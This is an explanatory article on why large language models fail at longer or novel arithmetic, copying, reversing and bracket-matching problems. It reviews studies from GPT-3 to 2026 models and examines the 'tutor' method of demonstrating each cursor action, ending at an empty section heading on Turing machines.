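# Out-of-distribution failures of large language models, and whether step-by-step demonstrations can close the gap

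## What it means for a problem to lie outside the training distribution

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict, piece by piece, what is likely to come next, and it answers questions in the same way. Such models often fail on problems that are longer than their training examples or that combine familiar operations in a new way, even when the rule is simple enough for a schoolchild. Researchers call these problems out-of-distribution (OOD) because the training data, or the examples in the model's input, did not cover problems of their kind. One proposed remedy is a step-by-step demonstration, a worked example that goes from problem to answer in steps so small that each is familiar even though the whole problem is not.

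### How a model produces text and learns a task

The program first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Chang and Bergen (2023), in *Language Model Behavior*, give the example of "This is preposterous!", which might be split into six tokens: "this", "is", "prepo", "ster", "ous" and the exclamation mark. The model then uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, usually between 30,000 and 250,000 tokens. A simple rule picks either the most probable token or a random one in proportion to the probabilities. The program adds this token to the end of the text and repeats the computation. The model cannot change tokens it has already written.

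The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, developers run the model over billions of tokens of text and gradually change the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. They don't teach the model addition separately at this stage, but the text includes sums.

Developers can then teach the model a particular task through fine-tuning, which trains the weights further on examples of that task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands. Few-shot prompting leaves the weights unchanged, and the user instead puts a few examples into the model's input, adds a new question, and lets the model continue. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) made this method prominent with OpenAI's GPT-3. The paper's addition examples had the form "Q: What is 48 plus 76? A: 124.", and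 the model was usually given between 10 and 100 examples of a task, because no more would fit into the input.

### Where the line runs

*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 400 papers on language processing, treats the training data as following a distribution p(x, y) over problems x and their correct answers y. This distribution is the product of p(x), how often each problem appears, and p(y|x), which answer belongs to it. A test is out-of-distribution if at least one of these factors differs from training, and in-distribution otherwise. When a model trained on three-digit addition is tested on thirty-digit addition, only p(x) changes, because the rule that determines the answer is the same. Hupkes and colleagues call this a covariate shift and regard it as the easiest kind of shift to handle without further training,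 which makes failures on it more puzzling.

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, attach a number to the gap. Their measure Δ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of problems. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no problem in common. If the loss (the penalty for a wrong output) lies between 0 and B, and there are n training examples, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ:

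expected test loss ≤ average training loss + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n)

So good training results carry over when n is large and Δ is small. But if the training sums have up to five digits and the test sums have thirty, no test problem could have occurred in training, so Δ is 1 and the right-hand side is at least 2B, twice the largest possible loss. The bound then places no useful limit on the error. It doesn't imply failure either, because it is only an upper limit, and a model that had learned the general rule would pass the test even with Δ at 1. Zhao and colleagues hold that the size of the gap governs success, but this doesn't follow from the theorem, so the claim has to rest on their experiments.

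Judging whether a problem lies outside the training distribution requires knowledge of the training data, and outsiders have little for most large models. Hupkes and colleagues use the label "assumed shift" for studies that presume a gap between training and test data without checking it, in some cases because the data are not public. Even researchers with access to the data cannot always settle the question. Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions in their test, written with a plus sign or the word "plus", and found 17. They found 2 of 2,000 subtractions. Rote recall is therefore an unlikely explanation for most of the correct answers, though the search would have missed sums laid out in the columns of a table. For some word puzzles, such as unscrambling letters, they thought it unlikely that the task had occurred in pretraining but could not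 be certain. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the danger that a model looks robust merely because the benchmark resembles its pretraining data.

Experimenters therefore define what is out-of-distribution relative to data they control. In *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2022) call a test in-distribution if its numbers have no more digits than those in the fine-tuning data or the prompt's examples, and out-of-distribution if they have more. A stricter method is to train a model from scratch. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), the researchers trained a model on machine-written stories that should contain no typing errors, then introduced errors, which were almost certainly new to it. Zhao and colleagues trained theirs on artificial strings of letters. They also fine-tuned two existing models, LLaMA3-8B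 and Qwen3-14B, on the same material, which was strange enough that the models' answers had been random beforehand.

If out-of-distribution problems are defined relative to the examples a pretrained model is given, its successes are harder to interpret than its failures. A model that adds thirty-digit numbers after five-digit examples may be using something it learned in pretraining rather than from the examples. If it can't add them, it failed despite any help from pretraining.

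### Four kinds of shift

The most obvious shift is in length, as when the examples have up to five digits and the test has thirty. Succeeding on such a test is called length generalisation. The test problems need not be longer than the training ones. Zhao and colleagues trained on strings of four letters and tested on strings of two to six, and *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a model whose training leaves out one length and includes the others. Length can also shift in prose tasks. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), the task is to name the book that a passage comes from, and the passage length increases from 10–64 words to 128.

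A shift in content changes the symbols but keeps the length. For example, a model may be trained on random numbers such as 8 3 2 5 and tested on 2 2 2 2. Qian and colleagues control this shift with a parameter α, the probability that a digit repeats the one before it. At α = 0.1 the digits are random. Five random digits are all the same once in 10,000 draws on average, so a training set of 2,000 random numbers, the size they used for copying, most likely contains no such number. They still count 2 2 2 2 2 as in-distribution for a model trained on up to five digits because they classify problems by length, even though its content is close to new.

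A problem can also combine familiar operations in a new way. Zhao and colleagues use one operation that moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR, and another that moves the first letter to the end, giving PPLEA. In one experiment, the training data contain the alphabet shift applied twice and the two operations together in either order, while the test asks for the first-letter move applied twice, which gives PLEAP. Success on such a test is compositional generalisation, which Hupkes and colleagues define as systematically recombining elements already learned. A test with an operation that never occurred in training is harder, because a model cannot produce that operation through recombination alone.

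Finally, format is how the problem is written. For instance, the examples might use "48 + 76 =" while the test uses "What is 48 plus 76?" Zhao and colleagues vary the format by inserting, deleting or replacing single tokens in the question. *From Approximation to Emergence* counts even the scoring rule as part of the distribution. The rule matters in arithmetic, where the usual score is exact match, which counts an output as correct only if every symbol is right.

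These shifts rarely occur alone. A number with more than ten digits must repeat a digit, and a random thirty-digit number contains on average about three pairs of adjacent equal digits. Testing a model on longer numbers therefore also tests it slightly on different content.

### Two hundred cases

There are about 8 × 10^59 pairs of thirty-digit numbers, so a pair drawn at random has almost certainly never appeared in any text. The school method of addition splits the sum of such a pair into thirty small sums, worked from right to left. Each small sum is two digits plus the carry from the previous column. The total is at most 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, so the carry is always 0 or 1, and a column has only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible cases. Each case determines one digit to write and one carry to pass on.

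The middle column of a three-digit sum can contain any two digits, with or without a carry from the right, which makes 200 possible cases. For instance, 105 + 206 has two zeros and a carry in that column. A model could in principle learn every case without training on any four-digit sums. Qian and colleagues fine-tuned on 1,000 sums of one to five digits, which contain about 3,000 columns if the lengths are evenly spread, or an average of fifteen per case. Their basic few-shot prompt contains only four sums, with fourteen columns in total, so the model must have learned nearly all the cases in pretraining, and the prompt can only show how to use them.

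The ordinary way of writing sums hides this structure. 444 + 555 is 999, but 445 + 555 is 1000, so changing the last digit of one number can change every digit of the answer. A model that writes the answer from left to right has to start with the leading digit, and Lee and colleagues point out that this digit depends on all the digits of both numbers. If the model writes the answer in reverse, each new digit depends on one digit from each number and a carry.

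A scratchpad is a fixed format for writing out the intermediate results of a procedure, and researchers usually teach it to a model by fine-tuning. In the simpler of two scratchpads that Lee and colleagues use, the working for 128 + 367 has three lines: 5 with carry 1, 9 with carry 0, 4 with carry 0. The model writes the answer, 495, after these lines. Chain of thought is a looser term for any steps that a model writes before its answer, often in ordinary sentences. Qian and colleagues use a method they call a tutor, which breaks the work into single actions, such as moving a cursor by one place.

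Addition can be done column by column, but a model will not necessarily learn to do it that way. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, looked inside small transformers (the type of network behind nearly all language models) and found something like the school method. The first layer mostly added the digits in each position, and the second determined where a carry was due and added it. In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), small transformers learned the digits of a sum from the highest to the lowest, the opposite of the order in which carries move, even when the output format was reversed. Their task was harder because they had to add four numbers instead of two, which gives each column 40,000 cases by the same count as before. The two results are therefore not in direct conflict, but they suggest that a model cannot be relied on to find the convenient decomposition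 (the division of a problem into steps) by itself, which is a reason to demonstrate it.

Suppose that a model has learned all 200 cases without error. It must still find the right column, which is called locating. In "128+367" the 8 and the 7 are four characters apart. The distance is six for five-digit numbers and thirty-one for thirty-digit numbers, which is farther than in any short example. The model must also keep the carry until the next column needs it, and it can write the carry down in a scratchpad but not in an ordinary answer. The carry and the current position together form the state of the computation, which is everything about the progress so far that the next step depends on. Finally, the model has to repeat the step once for every column and then stop. Qian and colleagues found a failure at this stage when they trained a model on detailed working for sums of one to five digits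 and gave it a six-digit sum. The model processed five columns, skipped the remaining digit and gave its result.

A familiar step is also not quite the same task in an unfamiliar context. At the twentieth column, the model computes its next token from a text that already contains two long numbers and nineteen columns of working. This is more than any of its examples contained, and the model has to find the three relevant digits within it. A person with pencil and paper hardly notices the difference. How much it matters for a language model is an open question, and the conditions under which teaching the steps leads to success on the whole problem depend on the answer.

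## The recorded failures, from GPT-3 to present models

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on addition separately for each number of digits. With examples in the prompt, it got every two-digit sum and 80.2% of three-digit sums right. *A Survey on GPT-3* (2022) reprints the scores for longer numbers, which were 25.5% at four digits and 9.3% at five. Subtraction accuracy also fell, from 98.9% at two digits to 94.2% at three, 26.8% at four and 9.9% at five. The examples helped, since without them GPT-3 got 76.9% of two-digit sums and only 4% of four-digit sums right.

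The drop is too steep to be explained by a constant error rate per column. If GPT-3 had the same chance of getting each column right at every length, its score of 80.2% on three-digit addition would imply about 93% accuracy per column, and it would have got about 69% of five-digit sums right. It actually got 9.3%. Something besides the number of columns must have made longer sums harder, and it may be that GPT-3 had presumably seen far fewer long numbers than short ones in pretraining. A mismatch with the prompt probably wasn't the cause, because each length was tested separately and the examples would have had as many digits as the question.

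Few of the test sums occur in GPT-3's training text, but *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022) reports that accuracy depends on much simpler overlaps with the pretraining text, down to a single term. A model may do better on a sum it has never seen if one of the two numbers is common. The paper recommends ruling out such effects before claiming that a model can reason. The link doesn't prove that models recall answers, though, since common numbers are often small or round and might be easier for that reason.

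Fine-tuning gives experimenters more control over which lengths a model has practised. In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) trained T5, a pretrained text-to-text model from Google, on questions such as "What is 52 plus 148?", with the numbers written in several ways. In ordinary notation, a T5 with 220 million parameters (weights) barely learned two-digit addition from 1,000 examples and scored zero from five digits on. With spaces between the digits it did much better, but its accuracy still fell to zero at fifteen digits. The best notation labelled each digit with its place value, so that 832 became "8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0". Accuracy then stayed close to 100% up to fifteen digits, and with these labels T5 learned to add numbers of up to 60 digits.

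In those tests the training sums were as long as the test sums. When the test sums were longer, T5 failed, and neither more training examples nor a larger model (up to three billion parameters) fixed this. More examples did make up for a bad notation, since with enough of them every notation reached at least 97% on lengths seen in training. Nogueira and colleagues thought that larger models, more computing power and more data would all fail to solve the length problem, which was a bold conclusion to draw from models of this size.

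### Copying and reversing

Qian and colleagues also tested copying, which, unlike addition, requires a model only to find the right digits, not to calculate with them. A program builds each test string one digit at a time. It repeats the current digit with probability α and picks each of the nine others with probability (1 − α)/9, so α = 0.1 gives random digits. Runs of the same digit average two digits at α = 0.5 and ten at α = 0.9. At α = 1 the whole string is one digit repeated.

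The GPT-3 prompt contained four examples of copying, two with mixed digits (8 3 2 2 and 3 9 4 3 2) and two with a single repeated digit (7 7 7 7 and 6 6 6 6 6). GPT-3 then copied random numbers of up to 80 digits almost perfectly. When the number was a single repeated digit, it copied perfectly up to five digits but did not do well beyond about 30. A random 80-digit number contains about eight pairs of adjacent equal digits, so GPT-3 could copy short repeats. It had trouble only with long runs, even though the prompt included examples of repeated digits.

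T5 did worse. After fine-tuning on 2,000 random numbers of up to five digits, it copied random numbers of seven digits almost perfectly but failed on longer ones. On five repeated digits it scored 78%, although it had trained on numbers of that length. Its rare errors on random numbers also involved repetition. For example, it copied the digits 6 0 6 0 6 5 in one input as 6 0 6 5. Qian and colleagues then trained a T5 on repetitive numbers of up to 80 digits, and it still made mistakes on long ones. Length and repetition seem to be separate problems, since repetition caused errors even at lengths the model had trained on.

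Reversing a list was harder than copying one. Given four examples of three to five nouns each, GPT-3 did not do well beyond 20 items, and T5, fine-tuned on lists of up to five, tended to write only part of a longer list. Qian and colleagues suggest that the reason is the distance between each item the model writes and its source in the original list. When a model copies a list of n items, each item is n places after its source. When it reverses the list, the first item it writes is one place from its source, the second is three, and the k-th is 2k − 1. The greatest distance in a five-item example is therefore nine, but the twentieth item written when reversing a longer list is 39 places from its source. The copying test used digits and the reversing test used nouns, which may also have affected the results.

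### New combinations of familiar parts

Models also fail for reasons other than length and repetition. *On the Compositional Generalization Gap of In-Context Learning* (Hosseini, Vani and colleagues, 2022) tested new combinations in semantic parsing, the task of turning an ordinary sentence into a formal query or command. Its datasets included GeoQuery, which requires database queries in SQL; CFQ, which contains questions such as "Who directed Elysium"; and SCAN, which contains short commands such as "walk thrice".

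Hosseini and colleagues used two portions of each dataset that differ in structure. In CFQ and SCAN, single words and symbols are about equally frequent in both portions, but their combinations differ as much as possible. In GeoQuery, the two portions share no query templates. A test is in-distribution if the examples in the prompt come from the same portion as the question, and out-of-distribution if they come from the other. Hosseini and colleagues ran each test in both directions and averaged the results. They also chose the examples to cover the words in the question and the symbols in the correct answer. Ten examples covered all of them, so a model given ten could not fail because a word or symbol was missing from the prompt.

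Their measure is the relative gap, the share of in-distribution accuracy that a model loses on the out-of-distribution test:

relative gap = (in-distribution accuracy − out-of-distribution accuracy) / in-distribution accuracy

The relative gap is the share of its accuracy that a model loses out of distribution, so a fall from 40% to 30% is a gap of a quarter. On GeoQuery this gap was smaller for larger models in all four model families. On CFQ and SCAN, only Codex, OpenAI's model for program code, got above 1% either in or out of distribution, so the other models had almost no accuracy to lose. Comparing relative gaps alone can also miss progress. Two Codex models had similar relative gaps on SCAN, but the larger solved 16% of the out-of-distribution commands and the smaller 2%. Going from one example to ten narrowed Codex's gap on CFQ and GeoQuery and widened it on SCAN. Overall, larger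 models did better at new combinations, but in 2022 they were still far from reliable. It is also hard to tell how much of Codex's lead came from its size and how much from its training on code.

### A sentence spelled backwards

An informal experiment tested text-davinci-002, the version of GPT-3 that Qian and colleagues used, on text with every word spelled backwards. The prompt was "ehT niar ni niapS syats ylniam ni eht" ("The rain in Spain stays mainly in the"), so the right continuation was "nialp". GPT-3 began with "teg dluoc I" and soon fell into repeating "niar" and "segauq" until the output ended. When the line was spelled normally, it immediately supplied "plain". The experimenter concluded that GPT-3 had picked up the backwards spelling but had failed to extend its goal of writing coherent text to the new situation. This was a single output, and the tokens were chosen partly at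 random. But Brown and colleagues also found that GPT-3 was weak at handling reversed words. In one of their word puzzles, it had to restore words spelled backwards, and it managed only 0.44% even with examples.

Readers objected that the test was unfair. One pointed to the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. A common word may be a single token, while the same word backwards becomes several fragments with no obvious relation to the original. Another reader had fine-tuned a small model, GPT-Neo-125M, to reverse sequences of letters separated by spaces, which avoids this difficulty. The model failed to learn the pattern even after long training, but learned it right away when each letter was numbered, as in "1 W 2 O 3 R 4 D 5 S". This is only a forum anecdote, but if it's right, tokenisation was not the whole problem, and the model also needed a way to tell the positions apart.

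Another objection was that GPT-3 had no time to think, and that a person who had to type each token after about a second would also produce gibberish. The reply was that people can decide to spend longer on a hard problem, which GPT-3 could not, and that a test should expose this limit instead of making allowances for it. The output shows a limit of GPT-3, but we can infer little from it about whether a model that could write out intermediate steps would also fail.

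### Rival explanations

These failures could have several causes, which lead to different predictions. One possible cause is irregular tokenisation. Nogueira and colleagues point out that a tokeniser might split 132 into "1" and "32" but 232 into "23" and "2", so the same token position can stand for one digit or two. If this is the cause, a model should succeed once every digit is its own token. Separating the digits did raise accuracy in their experiments, but only on lengths T5 had been trained on. Qian and colleagues also put spaces between the digits, and their models still failed. Tokenisation can therefore explain why T5 learned so little from 1,000 ordinary sums, but not why it failed beyond its training lengths.

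Qian and colleagues suspect that the main difficulty is finding the right place in the input. The transformer architecture has no built-in record of word order, as Chang and Bergen explain, so developers add information about each token's position or the distance between tokens. A model copying random digits can often do without this information by matching the last few digits it has written to the input and continuing from there. In a row of 2s, every place looks the same, so the model has to count or keep track of its position. If this explanation is right, errors should occur even when no calculation is needed, increase with repetition, and consist of skipped, doubled or misaligned digits. T5's error on 6 0 6 0 6 5 fits this prediction. In that input, 0 6 is followed once by 0 and once by 5, and T5 continued from the wrong match. However, Qian and colleagues inferred their explanation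 from the outputs and did not look inside the models.

Another possible cause is that a model has only a fixed amount of computation for each token. The leading digit of a long sum can depend on every column, so at some length the computation should no longer be enough. This predicts that models will fail at addition at much shorter lengths than at copying, which takes the same small step for each token. GPT-3's results are consistent with this. It scored 9.3% on five-digit sums and nearly 100% on copying 80 random digits, although the two experiments used different versions of the model and different notation. The explanation also predicts that writing out the steps will help, but it doesn't explain why a long row of 2s should be harder to copy than random digits.

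Finally, the model may rely on cases it memorized in training. Accuracy should then be higher for more frequent cases and fall quickly with length, because there are 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers and 8.1 billion pairs of five-digit numbers. GPT-3's results on addition fit this well, but its results on copying don't. An 80-digit random number has almost certainly never occurred in any text, and a long row of one digit is presumably more common, yet GPT-3 copied the row less well. No single cause explains all the results. Memory and limited computation best fit those on addition, and locating best fits those on copying and reversing.

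### Which failures remain

Short sums are no longer much of a problem. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports scores of 98.5% to 100% on simple addition for four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. None were fine-tuned for arithmetic, and all are much smaller than GPT-3, which has 175 billion. However, *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) reports that even leading systems still make occasional errors on two- and three-digit sums.

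Long sums remain difficult for large language models. Bie and colleagues gave each of their models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 100 random sums at every length from one to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. Most models already made a noticeable share of errors at twenty digits. As the numbers grew longer, accuracy dropped well below 100% for every model except a version of Gemini that could run code. The test covered only answers given without visible working. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

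The causes are easier to infer from the errors than from the scores. Many errors were misalignments, in which the model added the numbers as if one had been shifted sideways. For example, it might begin its answer to 555555 + 123456 with 567900, which is how the answer to 5555550 + 123456 begins. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched such a shifted sum, which would happen by chance about 0.002% of the time. Many other errors were what they call close carries, where a column adds up to 9 and the model carries anyway, or adds up to 10 and the model fails to carry. Together, the two types made up 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's.

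Misalignment is a failure to locate digits correctly, and tokenisation seems to affect it. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 most often shifted a number by three places, while the Gemini and Gemma models usually shifted it by one. Bie and colleagues attribute this difference to the number of digits in a token. GPT-5's tokeniser splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left, and the model was significantly more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. The earlier suspicion about tokens was therefore partly right, but smaller tokens changed the typical error without removing it.

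Close-carry errors seem more independent of one another. If the model errs with probability p at each column that adds up to 9 or 10, the probability that it gets n such columns right is (1 − p)^n. A random 100-digit sum has about 19 of these columns, so with p at 5%, the model would avoid close-carry errors in only 38% of such sums. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, so its decline in accuracy is closer to what a constant error rate would produce, a pattern that did not fit GPT-3.

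It is harder to say whether current models still fail at copying, because nobody seems to have published a repeat of Qian and colleagues' test on them. In the arithmetic results, the version of Gemini that could run code sometimes gave a wrong answer because it miscopied the number its own program had computed, which hints that the problem remains.

Most models in one test could follow long chains of reasoning. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, tested sixteen open-weight models, which anyone can download. They gave each model a chain of "If A then B" rules with random names, followed by a starting fact, and asked whether the last statement in the chain was true. At 128 rules, all seven models that answer directly scored 100%. Of the nine that write out their reasoning first, seven scored at least 95% and the other two scored 85% and 70%.

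But the perfect scores at 128 rules are weak evidence that the models followed the chain. The correct answer was always "True", so a model could score 100% by answering "True" whenever the rules looked connected. The seven direct models could write at most 128 tokens, too few to go through 128 rules one by one. In another part of the test, Islam and colleagues added a statement that contradicted one link in a chain of only five rules, and counted "Indeterminate" as correct. The direct models scored zero or almost zero and mostly still answered "True", while the models that reason first scored between 7.5% and 72.5%. Some models may have misunderstood the options, because the prompt did not tell them to choose "Indeterminate" when premises conflict.

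A bracket-matching test leaves less room for guessing. In *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization*, Takashiro, Koyama and colleagues (2026) used strings from a Dyck language, which consists of correctly nested brackets, with 30 kinds of bracket and at most five levels of nesting. After each symbol, the model must output the closing bracket that is due next, or an asterisk if none is open. After "({[]", for example, the answer is "}".

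Takashiro and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, an open-weight model with about four billion parameters, on 10,000 bracket strings of at most 40 symbols. It did well at those lengths, but at 20,480 symbols its accuracy was close to 50%, the level of chance. Chance is this high because a typical test string begins with "[" and then repeats "()". After each "(" the answer is ")", which the model can predict from the last symbol. After each ")" the answer is "]", which it can predict only if it still has access to the first bracket. A model that has lost the first bracket therefore gets half the answers right. The training strings were random, without this regular pattern, so the drop reflects a change of content as well as length. The same training strings were enough for a small network, which the researchers designed to carry a running state from symbol to symbol, to keep about 80% accuracy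 at a length of 100,000.

Takashiro and colleagues also gave the task to Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, without fine-tuning or tools. The prompt contained the complete algorithm in pseudocode, with instructions to follow it symbol by symbol. Accuracy still fell rapidly with length, and sooner than the fine-tuned Qwen model's. The working took up so much of the permitted output that the researchers could not test these models reliably beyond roughly 1,000 symbols. In a published excerpt of Claude Opus 4.5's working, placeholders such as "[updated stack]" soon replace the list of open brackets. Because the prompt supplied the whole algorithm, the errors cannot have come from not knowing it.

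## The case for demonstrating every action: the language model with a tutor

The bracket-matching test showed that a model can't reliably carry out a procedure from a description alone. The most hopeful response is that descriptions and ordinary worked examples leave out too much. A teacher showing a child how to add writes down intermediate results, but she also points at two digits, adds them, moves her finger one column to the left, and stops when no digits are left. Qian and colleagues argue that a language model also needs demonstrations of the pointing and the stopping, and that it can then handle problems much longer than its examples. They reached this view after several milder remedies had failed.

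### Remedies that fell short

The simplest remedy is to label the digits. In a row of 2s every digit looks the same, so Qian and colleagues put a letter before each one. Ordered markers turn 2 2 2 into A 2 B 2 C 2, while random markers might give E 2 X 2 J 2. After fine-tuning on labelled numbers of up to five digits, T5 copied five repeated digits perfectly, up from 78% without labels. It also did better on longer numbers, though not as well as GPT-3 did without labels. With ordered markers, a model fine-tuned on up to five digits was trained only on the labels A to E, so the sixth digit comes with a new label. Random markers avoid this because even short examples can use many letters, but they did not solve the copying problem either.

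Markers can also show which digits belong to the same column. With random markers, 11 + 25 might become G 1 C 1 + G 2 C 5, where G marks both tens digits and C both units, so a model can find the two digits of a column by matching letters. The markers helped T5 with addition, with or without written steps, but did not make it reliable on long sums. On the reversing task, they made no significant difference.

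A model can also get better information about position from its architecture. A transformer processes each token by combining it with other tokens, using weights called attention. Most transformers merge a token's content and position into one list of numbers before computing these weights. DeBERTa keeps the two separate and makes attention depend on the distance between tokens. Qian and colleagues fine-tuned a version with 140 million parameters. It scored 100% on copying and nearly 100% on addition at the lengths it had trained on, but it failed to copy longer numbers and got none of the longer sums right.

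Qian and colleagues also trained T5 and DeBERTa to reverse lists without any pretraining. T5 still did not reverse the short lists well after 200,000 training steps. DeBERTa got all of them right within 2,000 steps, while its accuracy on longer lists fell. This suggests that better information about position made it easier to learn both the training lengths and a rule that works only for those lengths.

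The next approach was to write out the steps. *Show Your Work* (2021), which introduced the scratchpad, used it to train models to add numbers of one to eight digits. According to Qian and colleagues, even 100,000 such examples did not give a model with a billion parameters good accuracy on longer sums. Their own version is more detailed. For each column, it lists the two digits, the incoming carry, the sum, the new carry and the digit to write, then attaches that digit to the result so far. GPT-3 improved with coarse steps, more with fine ones, and more still when the steps included markers. T5 gained much less on longer sums, perhaps because fine-tuning overfits (fits its examples too closely) more easily than prompting does. DeBERTa still got none of the longer sums right.

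The written steps for reversing a list show that a demonstration can look detailed without breaking down the hard part. The example names the items (A is bike, B is cat, C is pen), lists them in the opposite order, and then copies out the answer. The second step is the original task of reversing the list, and the example makes it no easier. Accuracy on longer lists did not significantly improve.

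Qian and colleagues went furthest by giving every digit a name, such as S[B] for the tens digit of the first number. To refer back to a digit, the model only has to write its name, and the system copies in the value. T5 scored 100% on sums of up to five digits and 0% on sums of six to ten. When they trained it on sums of up to ten digits instead, it again solved the lengths it had seen and failed on longer ones. This was the model that added five columns of a six-digit sum and then gave its result. It had help fetching the digits, so its failure points to the other thing missing from the demonstration, which is how to tell when to stop.

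The last of these remedies uses ordinary computer programs for the calculations. GPT-3 writes a call such as add(1,5), a program computes the result and inserts it into the text, and GPT-3 continues from there. One program pairs up the digits of the two numbers by column, another adds, and a third joins the new digit to the result. GPT-3 did much better on longer sums with this help, but its accuracy still fell as the numbers grew. The programs always return the right result for their inputs, so the errors must have come from GPT-3's remaining work of copying digits into the calls, making the calls in the right order and stopping. Qian and colleagues attribute these errors to the copying.

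### A cursor and a handful of actions

The tutor removes this copying as well. The model now writes a sequence of actions instead of digits, and these actions move a cursor along the input and produce the output. "rmov" and "lmov" move the cursor one place to the right or left, respectively. "cpy" copies the digit under the cursor to the output. "add" takes one digit from each number and the carry, adds them, writes the last digit of the sum and updates the carry. An end test returns "end=T" (true) if the cursor has passed the last digit and "end=F" (false) otherwise.

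The full sequence for copying 1 1 2 is:

rmov, end=F, cpy, rmov, end=F, cpy, rmov, end=F, cpy, rmov, end=T

The cursor has to start just before the first digit, because the sequence begins with a move. Each group of three items copies one digit, and the fourth move takes the cursor past the 2. Reversing a list works the same way, except the cursor starts at the other end and "lmov" replaces "rmov".

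For addition, the cursor marks a column and starts just to the right of the units. The sum 58 + 67 goes as follows:

| Items in the sequence | Digits in the column | Calculation | Written so far | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lmov, end=F, add | 8 and 7 | 8 + 7 + 0 = 15 | 5 | 1 |
| lmov, end=F, add | 5 and 6 | 5 + 6 + 1 = 12 | 25 | 1 |
| lmov, end=T | none | none | 25 | 1 |

The answer is 125, but the output is 25 and the carry of 1 is left over. The sequence that Qian and colleagues describe ends here, and none of their actions writes a leftover carry. About 60% of sums of two random numbers of equal length leave a final carry, so the reported accuracy of 100% would be impossible unless something wrote it. The program most likely writes it when the end test returns true. One more "add" on an empty column would also produce it (0 + 0 + 1 = 1), but the published sequence doesn't include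 that step.

It is also unclear whether the program or the model writes the T or the F in the end test. The paper describes the test only as an operation that checks whether the cursor has reached the end, and Yan, Qian and Wang's talk slides, *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic Induction*, define it only as a check for whether any digit is left. If the program supplies the letter, the model only has to react to it. If the model has to write it, then after 63 moves along a row of 2s it must determine whether there is a 64th, and GPT-3 failed at this kind of counting when it copied long rows unaided. The slides assume that the model has already learned all the individual actions, and the paper's word "checks" suggests an operation that looks at the cursor's real position. Both fit better with a program that supplies the result, but neither is conclusive.

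### Fifteen examples

Qian and colleagues tested the tutor with two models. They fine-tuned T5-base, which has 220 million parameters, on 15 examples per task, and put 15 examples into the prompt of GPT-3 (text-davinci-002). No example had more than five digits or items. Both models scored 100% at every length tested, up to 80 digits for copying repeated numbers, 30 digits for addition and 30 items for reversing. None of the other remedies achieved this on any of the three tasks.

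The comparison with those remedies is uneven because the number of examples differed. Without the tutor, T5 had 1,000 or 2,000 examples per task and still failed on longer problems, which makes its success with 15 more striking. But GPT-3 had only four examples in its prompt for the other methods, so some of its improvement with the tutor might come from having almost four times as many.

The tests also contain less variety than the lengths suggest. The correct action sequence depends on the length of the input, not on its digits. Copying 2 2 2 2 2 takes the same 17 items as copying 8 3 2 5 1, and copying n digits takes 3n + 2 items. Fifteen examples of one to five digits therefore contain at most five different sequences. Testing copying up to 80 digits adds 75 new sequences, and testing reversing and addition up to 30 digits adds 25 each (if both numbers in a sum are equally long). The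 perfect scores outside the training lengths therefore come from 125 different correct outputs, each of which repeats one group of three items and then adds the same short ending.

The three tasks have much in common. Copying repeats "rmov, end, cpy", reversing repeats "lmov, end, cpy", and addition repeats "lmov, end, add", so for the model they are the same task with different words. Reversing had been harder than copying because the distance between an item and its source grows. The program bridges that distance, so reversing is no longer harder.

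### Why a short loop should carry over

If the program supplies the result of the end test, the model can choose every action in a copying task from the last item alone:

| Last item | What comes next |
|---|---|
| start of the task, or cpy | rmov |
| rmov | the end test |
| end=F | cpy |
| end=T | stop |

A one-digit example (rmov, end=F, cpy, rmov, end=T) already contains all of these rules. An 80-digit number takes 242 items, so the problem as a whole is still out-of-distribution, but each decision is in-distribution as long as the model bases it on the last item. The model doesn't have to find a digit in the input or keep track of its progress, because the cursor's position records that. Repeated digits also stop being a problem, because the model never has to tell one 2 from another.

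Fifteen short examples can't guarantee that the model learns to stop according to the end test, because they are equally consistent with a rule that stops after five rounds whatever the test returns. T5 had learned something like that rule from the named digits. Qian and colleagues argue that very small steps leave far fewer plausible rules in the hypothesis space, the set of rules that a model might settle on. They say this gives the model a "much higher" chance of finding the right rule, but acknowledge that there is no guarantee. A rule that counts rounds is also more complicated than one that reacts to the last item, which is some reason to expect the model to learn the simpler one.

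In the August 2022 version of the paper, Qian and colleagues make a further argument, which they later cut. They compare a demonstration to a run of an algorithm. An algorithm with a missing step will usually give the wrong result. If a demonstration leaves out a step, the model has to work it out from examples, which is likely to introduce errors, and the errors add up as more steps go missing. By this standard, even a detailed scratchpad leaves out a step in every column, because it shows that 1 and 5 are added but not how to find them among the other digits.

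### The Turing machine and the theorem behind it

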